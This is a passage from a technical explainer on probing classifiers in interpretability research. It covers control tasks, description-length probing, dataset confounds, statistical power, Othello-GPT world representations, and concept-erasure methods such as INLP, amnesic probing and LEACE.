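Zhu and Rudzicz argued in 2020 that choosing probes by selectivity and choosing them by gain are nearly equivalent. If we measure selectivity with cross-entropy instead of accuracy, both criteria subtract the probe's loss on the real task from a reference loss. Each loss is the sum of a true entropy, which does not depend on the probe, and a divergence, which measures how far the probe falls short of the best possible predictions. Therefore, only the divergences can make the two criteria rank probes differently.

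Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, note that such formulations contain terms that researchers can't compute and have to ignore in practice. This omits a great deal for control tasks, because a hidden state that identifies the word also determines its random tag. The tag's true entropy given the hidden state is therefore zero, and the control loss comes entirely from the probe's imperfect predictions.

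Li and colleagues had GPT-2 predict labels itself, rather than training a classifier on its hidden states. They gave the model a sentence followed by the word to be labeled, and it predicted the label as the next token. They froze the model's weights and trained only a prefix, a set of activations for 200 artificial tokens placed before the text. This is not strictly a probe, because the prefix changes the hidden states that follow it.

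| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The two standard ways of checking a probe give opposite results for prompting. Prompting ranks last of the three methods on selectivity, with 19.8 points against 24.4 and 40.8, but first on the random-weight baseline, because on an untrained GPT-2 it barely beats always guessing the most common tag.

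Control accuracy reflects both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can identify words from the hidden states. When the network had random weights, all three methods did worse on the control task, and prompting fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Control accuracy should depend little on the network if, as Hewitt and Liang reasoned, only the probe itself can learn a control task. Selectivity is still useful for comparing probes on the same hidden states, but when it differs between two layers or two models, the cause may be how easily the probe can identify words rather than grammar.

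### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both had the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits to send, so the total would be the probe's cross-entropy loss. But Bob does not have the probe, and sending its weights would take bits too.

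The online code gets around this by having both of them train the probe as they go. They agree beforehand on its architecture, its random starting point and the training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. With S blocks, of which the first has t₁ labels, the code length is

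L = t₁ log₂ K + Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} (loss in bits on block i+1 of the probe trained on blocks 1 to i)

If 1,000 statements, each true or false, are split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500, the labels in the first block take 100 bits to encode. If the probe trained on that block gives every correct label in the second block a probability of 0.8, the second block takes 400 × 0.322, or about 129 bits. If the retrained probe gives every correct label in the last block a probability of 0.95, that block takes 37 bits, for a total of 266. With another model's hidden states, the first probe might give correct labels a probability of only 0.5, while the retrained probe still reaches 0.95. The total would then be 537 bits. The final probes for the two models are equally good, but the second model's probe needed more examples. The code length is closely related to the area under the learning curve, so it includes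 the comparison that Zhang and Bowman made by reducing the training data.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the data split into eleven blocks, the first holding 0.1% of it. On ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet include context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random tags. This is expected because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag also depends on context. The code was nevertheless shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. On the first contextual layer, the code lengths were 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. In eight of ten probe settings on the word vectors, accuracy was lower on the real tags than on the random ones or did not separate the two properly, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

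Description length also makes the random-weight baseline more informative. For parts of speech, Voita and Titov's probes scored 91.3% on word vectors alone, 95.7% with random layers on top and 97.8% with trained layers. Their description lengths, measured with online coding, were respectively 24.5, 38.5 and 58.8 times shorter than that of a code that treats all tags as equally likely. For coreference, random layers raised accuracy slightly over word vectors, from 89.9% to 90.7%, but increased description length from 60 to 65 kilobits.

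Another version, the variational code, explicitly includes the description length of the probe's weights. It gave similar results in these experiments and also pruned the probe. On the first contextual layer, the two hidden layers of the part-of-speech probe shrank to 55 and 35 units, while those of the control probe kept 272 and 260. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) nevertheless describes the online code as much tighter, based on 2018 work by Blier and Ollivier.

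Li and colleagues found a dependence on the representation that neither code removes. The online code for the random tags grew from 302 kilobits on the word vectors to 717 on the second contextual layer, presumably because word identity is harder to extract from that layer. Code length also depends on the chosen family of probes, as usable information does.

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure how separable two classes are without training a probe. They estimate how many random dimensions the hidden states need before a flat boundary can separate the classes, with fewer dimensions indicating greater separability. They applied this measure to Ministral 3 8B, a reasoning model, as it worked through nested true-or-false expressions. The two possible answers to a step became highly separable just before the model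 wrote that answer and much less separable soon afterwards, yet linear probes stayed accurate long after the step. Probe accuracy can therefore remain high even when the geometry of the representation changes greatly.

### Shortcuts in the dataset

Training a probe on random labels tests the probe, and training it on a network with random weights tests the network. Neither baseline can reveal that the real labels coincide with something else in the data.

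Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, deliberately built a dataset in which each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark. They took 250 questions each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction, or inference to the best explanation. A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But labels for type of reasoning and labels for benchmark were identical, so the probe could have been identifying either. The αNLI questions also had two answer options, while the others had four. Option count can't fully explain the result, because the probe also separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, and both have four options.

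Sahoo and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts each hidden state from the source, the number of options and the length of the model's response, and subtracted the prediction. A probe on what remained scored about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Source and type of reasoning coincide exactly, so subtracting everything that source linearly predicts also subtracts everything that type of reasoning linearly predicts. The score would have dropped to about chance even if Qwen represented the three types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the method may remove real signal, and they leave to future work a test that subtracts only option count and length. They do show that the original 100% score was not evidence about reasoning, because the dataset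 could not separate type of reasoning from source. A better dataset would include several types of reasoning in the same format and from the same source.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a design. It tested whether hidden states show what a user's request requires, using three yes-or-no properties that together give eight classes: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs computation, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. Half of the 1,600 training requests came from scenarios that each contained one request of every class, so in that half the topic could not predict the class.

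Three baseline classifiers used only the text, through word counts, short sequences of words and characters, and a sentence encoder called E5. This comparison matters because the text contains all the information that the hidden state does. On 920 ordinary test requests, the text-only classifiers got all three properties right 83% to 86% of the time, while linear probes on four open models did so 93% to 95% of the time. The wording alone was therefore enough to achieve most of the probes' accuracy on this test.

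The gap widened on 220 requests with misleading wording. One request asks how many cables a report lists and includes the answer, but the report's title, "Current Stock", suggests that answering requires live data. On these requests the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text-only classifiers 36% to 39%. The probes evidently extract something that these baselines miss. But their scores also fell by more than 30 points, so surface cues must account for part of their success on ordinary requests. A stronger text encoder might close some of the remaining gap. Language models also wrote and screened the misleading requests, which may have introduced other patterns.

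The right control depends on the shortcut a researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from runs in which a model reasoned step by step and copied each one into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled a state positive if the second run gave the correct answer. Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.84 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 on Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks. But earlier research had found that states from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often, so a probe might do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

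They built two control tasks to test that possibility. The first gives all states at the same position a single random label, much as Hewitt and Liang gave each word one random tag. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link between a particular state and its label. On LLaMA, probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.62 on the first control and 0.55 on the second, so position explains only a small part of the 0.84. All 50 probes, one for each task and model, did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The weakest probe, for a task about causal judgements on Qwen, had an AUROC of only 0.52, slightly below its score on the first control.

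Because the control shuffles labels across questions, it would not detect another shortcut. If some questions are easier than others, a probe could score well by recognising the easy ones.

### How many examples a comparison needs

Many of these comparisons depend on small differences in score. Voita and Titov found that their probes scored 97.48% and 97.31% on ELMo's two contextual layers with one random seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another, which reversed the ranking of the layers.

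Zhu and colleagues compare probes with McNemar's test, which considers only the test examples on which exactly one of two probes is right. If that is probe A in a cases and probe B in b cases, the statistic is

(a − b)² / (a + b)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose A alone is right on 40 of 1,000 test examples and B alone on 20. A leads by two points, and the statistic is 400/60, or 6.7. With 250 examples and the same proportions, the counts would be 10 and 5 and the statistic 1.7, so the same lead could easily be luck.

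Power is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists, and 80% is a common target. Zhu and colleagues estimated it by running probes on subsets of large datasets, always with four training examples for each test example:

- For a gap of about 13 points, between BERT and a version they had damaged by training it on scrambled text, 256 test examples were enough.
- For a gap of about 3 points, between BERT and the static word vectors GloVe in predicting tense, 1,024 test examples were too few and 4,096 were enough, which meant 16,384 training examples.
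- For a gap of about 1 point, between logistic regression and a small multilayer probe on BERT, even 16,384 test examples were too few.

These results fit the rule of thumb that halving the difference between two probes quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it, if the rate at which they disagree stays the same. Zhu and colleagues also derive training-set sizes from learning theory, but for the comparison with GloVe these ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million depending on the pilot data, so the measured power is a better guide. Selectivity needs more data than accuracy because it is the difference between two uncertain scores, which doubles the guaranteed margin of error in their analysis.

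These counts assume independent examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas had 1.77 million hidden states per layer for LLaMA, but these came from 9,120 questions, and states from the same chain of reasoning are very similar. They therefore put all the states from a question in either the training set or the test set. For the same reason, the number of questions is a safer guide to the precision of such a score than the number of states.

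### What the controls would add to the truth probe

The truth probe on Llama-3-8B labelled 94% of test statements correctly. To interpret that score, a researcher could train one classifier on the text of the statements and another on activations from the same network with random weights. A control task could randomly assign "true" or "false" to each city or person mentioned in the statements. The test set could cover topics absent from the probe's training data, with true and false statements in the same format.

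If the probe stayed well ahead in all these comparisons, with enough statements to make the margin reliable, we could conclude that training has made some property that closely tracks truth in such statements easy to extract. That property could still be something other than truth, such as how often people write similar sentences, because controls only test alternatives that someone has thought of. The score also wouldn't show whether the model uses the information, as Choo and colleagues acknowledge about their own probes.

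## Models whose contents are known in advance

Nobody knows what Llama-3-8B does with the truth of a statement, so the truth probe's results can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers avoid this problem by training a network on a task where they know which properties of the input matter, then testing whether probes identify those properties. The main experiments with Gaussian process probes also take this approach, using networks trained on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images.

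### Properties the task cannot use

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) studies networks trained for natural language inference. Such a network takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Even if a probe can recover the tense of the main verb from the network's hidden states, the network may not use tense to make this prediction.

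Ravichander and colleagues tested that conclusion with control datasets. Unlike a control task, which changes the labels the probe learns, a control dataset changes the data the network learns from. They started with MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs, and kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this dataset, so it cannot help the network choose an answer. They built two more datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular objects (43,178). For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of MultiNLI in which the property did vary.

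The simplest of the four networks adds up the vectors of a sentence's words. The other three are BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read the sentence in both directions, and they differ in how they combine the hidden states into one vector. The probe had one hidden layer of 200 units, and its training and test sentences shared none of the words that reveal the property. Each cell of the table gives two probe accuracies (%), where guessing gives 50%. The first is for when the property varied in the network's training data, and the second is for when it was constant.

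| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| BiLSTM, average state | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| BiLSTM, maximum of each activation | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

The second number is never more than 2.6 points below the first. If probe accuracy measured whether a model uses the information, the second number should be close to 50%.

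Much of the information came from GloVe, the pretrained word vectors that all four networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the whole of MultiNLI and replaced GloVe with random vectors, tense accuracy for the averaging BiLSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But pretrained vectors can't be the only source, because with random vectors and the smaller datasets, the probe still scored 63.8% when tense had varied and 63.1% when it had not.

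The control datasets were imperfect because an automatic parser labeled the tense and number of each sentence, and its labels matched those of the probing data only 88% to 89% of the time. Some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense dataset. An artificial task avoids this problem. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters a and b, and the premise implied the hypothesis if both began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues then inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, and a BiLSTM learned the task perfectly. A probe trained on the BiLSTM's hidden states still detected whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer.

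Networks with smaller hidden states did the task equally well but kept less information about the c. Spare capacity may therefore be one reason networks keep information they don't need.

### Equal roles, unequal strength

Probe scores also don't reliably show which of two properties matters more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries added up to an odd number. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new lists and had a separate output for each, so both features had the same role once computed.

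To measure how strongly a feature appears in the hidden states, Lampinen and colleagues reversed the direction of a probe and predicted the hidden state h from the feature z with linear regression. The share of variance the feature explains is

R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ(z) is the prediction and h̄ is the average hidden state. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

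Part of the gap arises because the network learns the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, and each leaves a different pattern in the hidden states. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of its four inputs. Features also explained less variance when they were rare in the training data or came later in a transformer's output. Simple features don't always dominate. Some image networks called ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first.

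An intervention confirmed that the network used both features. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added a multiple of that difference to the network's hidden state or subtracted it. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input, and it didn't affect the other answer unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, so the weaker signal influenced the output at least as much per unit of change.

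A linear probe with plenty of data should score close to 100% on both features, because the network's own linear output layer recovers both perfectly. Two features can therefore have equal probe scores even when one explains ten times as much variance as the other. With less data, the scores may differ even though both features play the same role in the network. For a yes-or-no feature that is positive half the time, the explained variance is proportional to the squared distance between the average hidden states of the two classes. With a tenfold difference in variance, the classes of the hard feature are about 3.2 times closer together, so a linear probe needs weights about 3.2 times larger to separate them by the same margin. Noise, or a training penalty on large weights, will generally hurt that probe more. Probe scores of 95% on tense and 80% on irony therefore do not show that the model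 relies more on tense.

A high score on a simple feature may not be a result of training. In this experiment, a linear classifier recovered the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

The imbalance also affects what a probe learns when its labels are ambiguous. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden states to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. On inputs where the two features disagreed, the classifiers mostly followed the easy one if both had been highly predictive. A probe whose training labels coincide with a simpler property is therefore likely to detect that property instead of the intended one, even if the network represents both.

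### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, received only the names of the squares played, such as "E3", and learned to predict the next one. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A version trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of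 0.02%, which shows that the model was not just reciting games.

Li and colleagues knew that the board determines the right answers, but not whether the model kept track of it. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% error on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with over 25% on the random network, so their success depended on what the model had learned. The researchers concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

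They then tested whether the model used it. To change a disc from white to black in the model's hidden state x, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted x until the probe reported the new board:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the desired board, and α is the step size. They edited every layer from the fourth on, because later layers otherwise pick up information about the original board. They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised the right moves for such boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses the board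 representation to choose moves.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model but labelled discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. This raised the best accuracy of linear probes from 75% to over 99%, slightly above the 98.7% that nonlinear probes had reached with the black and white labels.

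The exclusive-or problem arises only because the black-and-white probe uses the same weights for both players' turns. In positions where it is Black's turn, the linear probe for "mine" is also a linear probe for black. The nonlinear probe could combine whether a disc is "mine" with whose turn it is to find the disc's color. The model doesn't need this step because the rules are the same for both players.

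Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on the labels as well as the hidden states. When a linear probe fails, the property may be missing or stored nonlinearly, or the researcher may have chosen a category that does not match the model's. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The activation is a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity, but a nonlinear representation of distance.

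The new labels also simplified the edits. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the hidden state at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and worked as well as the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the linear board representation affects the predicted move only at certain layers, and that the model seems to develop and use it about halfway through. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found the board represented in seven models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 trained on Othello.

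Even here, the board does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the model's predicted moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the board filled up. Editing the board still worked in those positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edits. The model may therefore use a shortcut alongside the board late in the game.

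### Probes built from a known code

In the Othello work, the researchers had to find the right labels by experiment. If researchers know how a network encodes its input, they can calculate a probe's weights from that encoding. Zhang and McCoy (2026) do this in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* with filler-role codes, which combine each piece of content (the filler) with its position (the role). A filler-role code distinguishes "2, 5" from "5, 2", whereas adding the vectors for 2 and 5 gives the same result for both.

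Suppose the fillers are plain numbers and the two positions have the role vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The code for "2, 5" is then

2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (1, 1) = (7, 5)

and the code for "5, 2" is (7, 2). To read the first position, we multiply by (1, −1), which gives 7 − 5 = 2 for the first sequence and 7 − 2 = 5 for the second. The vector (1, −1) works because its product with the first role is 1 and its product with the second is 0.

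In Zhang and McCoy's version, fillers are vectors f_i, and the network's hidden state is approximately

h = W vec(Σ f_i r_iᵀ) + b

where r_i is the role of filler f_i, vec writes the resulting table of numbers as a single list, and W and b map that list to the hidden state. The weights of a probe for position j follow directly:

W_probe = F (u_jᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺

The factors act from right to left. W⁺ approximately undoes W, the middle factor uses the unbinding vector u_j to extract the filler at position j, and F compares that filler with the vector of each possible token.

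Zhang and McCoy specified the form of the code in advance but had to fit its vectors to the network's hidden states, so the constructed probe uses the same data as an ordinary one. Unlike ordinary probes, the constructed probes for a network all come from one code and share the same filler vectors.

Zhang and McCoy tested the method on recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse six-token sequences from a 20-token vocabulary without error. On the simplest type of network, trained probes identified the token at each position with 99.8% to 100% accuracy, and constructed probes did so with 93.2% to 100%. Zhang and McCoy also replaced the hidden state with the one predicted by the code, and the output was still right for at least 99.9% of sequences in all the networks. The probes therefore read a code in the simplest networks that is enough to produce the output, which is much better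 evidence about the mechanism than probe accuracy alone.

The constructed probes also did well on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They identified the subject of sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician" 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.9% for trained probes. But the code explained only 71% of the variance in the model's hidden states, and the sentences all had the same structure, so this is weaker evidence about how the model represents ordinary text.

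The result was different for GRUs, a more complex type of recurrent network. When a GRU had learned to reverse sequences, a trained linear probe identified the first token only 58.7% of the time and a constructed one 57.3%. Yet the network reproduced that token correctly every time, so its hidden state must have contained the information and the network must have used it. A linear probe can therefore do poorly on information the network needs, which is a reason for caution about Ravichander and colleagues' suggestion that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. Lampinen and colleagues discuss an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A system can thus in principle use information that no simple probe could read, although such calculations are too slow for many practical uses.

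## Removing what a probe finds

When researchers trained networks on artificial tasks, they decided in advance which properties mattered. They can't do this with a model like BERT, but they can delete information from its hidden states and let it finish its computation. If the model uses the information, its output should change. Deleting one property and nothing else is difficult when nobody knows exactly how the model stores it. The first widely used method relies on probes to find what to delete.

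### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), mainly to remove gender from text representations so that classifiers would treat people more fairly. The nullspace of a linear probe with weights w is the set of vectors h for which w · h = 0, so the probe gives all of them the same score. The smallest change that moves h into the nullspace is to subtract its component along w:

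h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

The truth probe in the earlier example had the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a constant of −1, and the new statement had the hidden state h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5). Since w · h is 3.05 and w · w is 5.25, we subtract 0.58 times w from h and get about (−0.36, −0.62, 0.21). Once we do the same for every other statement, all the hidden states have a dot product of zero with w, so the probe gives every statement a score of −1, or a 27% probability of being true.

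A new probe trained on the projected states can often still predict the property from other directions. INLP therefore projects out the new probe's direction too, and repeats the process until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Each round removes one dimension for a yes-or-no property and up to k dimensions for a property with k values.

These extra rounds can delete other information. Recall the network that writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and suppose each feature is either 0 or 1. The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly. Projecting out its direction leaves

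(cat/2 + happy) × (1, 1)

The two features are now mixed into one number. If all four combinations are equally common, a new probe can still get "cat" right 75% of the time. A second round deletes this number too, which removes "happy" along with "cat".

INLP also removes only the information that linear probes can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors of words associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still predicted it correctly 85.0% of the time.

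### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT uses to predict words. In their main experiment, they deleted a property from the last layer's hidden states and passed the result to the output layer, which chooses a word. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy without any deletion was 94%.

Almost any deletion might hurt the model, so "Amnesic Probing" adds two controls. The first deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second appends the correct label to each damaged hidden state and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

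| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
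| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with over 83% accuracy, but deleting this information from the model's representations slightly improved word prediction. Probe accuracy was lowest for dependency labels, yet deleting that information harmed word prediction the most. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from deletion (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of deleted directions differed greatly between properties, which makes the effects harder to compare.

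The result for dependency labels is much weaker than it looks, because INLP deleted nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and deleting random dimensions reduced accuracy almost as much. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, both kinds of deletion reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%.

### The LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a method defeats every linear probe if and only if it gives every class the same mean hidden state. A probe is defeated when it cannot achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, where the loss is cross-entropy or any other loss that is convex in the probe's score.

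One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. A probe's average loss on a class is therefore at least the loss it would have if every hidden state in that class equaled the class mean. If all the class means are equal, this replacement gives every input the same score, making the probe a constant predictor.

For the other half, take a yes-or-no property that is positive in a share q of cases, and start from the best constant guess, with w = 0. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to w is

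−q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. If they differ, the slope isn't zero, and a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ gives a probe that beats the constant guess.

The theorem applies to loss but not to accuracy. In the exclusive-or example, both class means are at the origin, yet a linear probe can reach 75% accuracy.

To defeat linear probes on a yes-or-no property, it is therefore enough to remove the difference between two means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does this with the smallest average squared change to the hidden states. If μ is the overall mean and the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, its formula for two classes reduces to

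h′ = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE reads the property with weights Σ⁻¹δ but subtracts it along δ, which can be a different direction. In the cat example, if the two features are independent, it reads "cat" with (1, −1) and subtracts it along (1, 0). This replaces "cat" with its average and leaves "happy" unchanged. INLP reads and subtracts along the same direction w, so the means still differ after one round unless w is parallel to δ.

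Mean projection is a simpler alternative that uses the INLP formula with δ in place of w. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

### The amnesic results revised

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 classes. INLP deleted 360 dimensions in 20 rounds and still left some part-of-speech information linearly readable, while LEACE deleted 17. INLP did the most damage when applied at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of random deletion.

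Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could also apply it at every layer of larger models. This raised the loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletion had no measurable effect. An older method, spectral attribute removal, raised the loss to 3.24. After either method, linear probes cannot recover part of speech from the data used to fit that method, so the extra loss from spectral attribute removal presumably comes from damage to other information.

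In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the full amnesic procedure for three of the six properties. Each cell gives word accuracy (%) after removing the property and after removing the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, accuracy was 94.1%.

| Method | Dependency labels | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
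|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this rerun, INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties. Mean projection and LEACE passed it for all three, but their effects were much smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by 87 points in the original study but by only 7 with LEACE. Removing fine-grained part of speech, rather than dependency labels, now had the largest effect.

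The random control is less strict for these methods than it seems, because it matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change. With masked words, the hidden states' cosine similarity to the originals was 0.97 after deleting 41 random directions, 0.81 after removing dependency labels with mean projection, and 0.89 after removing them with LEACE. Some of the extra damage may come from the larger change. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report a single run, and they couldn't get the data to retest named entities and phrase boundaries.

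### Deleting the wrong feature

Even a precise deletion can target the wrong feature. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on a correlated feature even if the property's own feature would allow perfect accuracy.

Suppose each hidden state is a pair (p, m), where p is the property's feature and m is a feature that the model uses for another task. The positive examples are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only p classifies all four correctly, and the nearest points are 1 away from its boundary. A probe that weights p and m equally also classifies all four correctly, but its nearest points are 1.41 away. Linear support vector machines, which INLP commonly uses as probes, maximise this distance, so they learn the second probe. Projecting out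 its direction changes the second number from m to (m − p)/2. If the model used only m for the other task, its answers now also depend on p, and its accuracy on that task may fall.

Kumar and colleagues checked this with classifiers trained not to use a given property. One classifier detected whether two sentences contradict each other, and it was trained not to use the presence of negation words such as "never". When negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, removing negation eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

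LEACE has a similar problem, even though it doesn't train a probe. Suppose a model stores only one number about each statement, s, which is 1 if the statement resembles common sentences and −1 if it doesn't. The model answers "true" when s is 1 and "false" otherwise. Let z be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. Both s and z are 1 for half of the statements and −1 for the other half, and they agree on 90% of statements.

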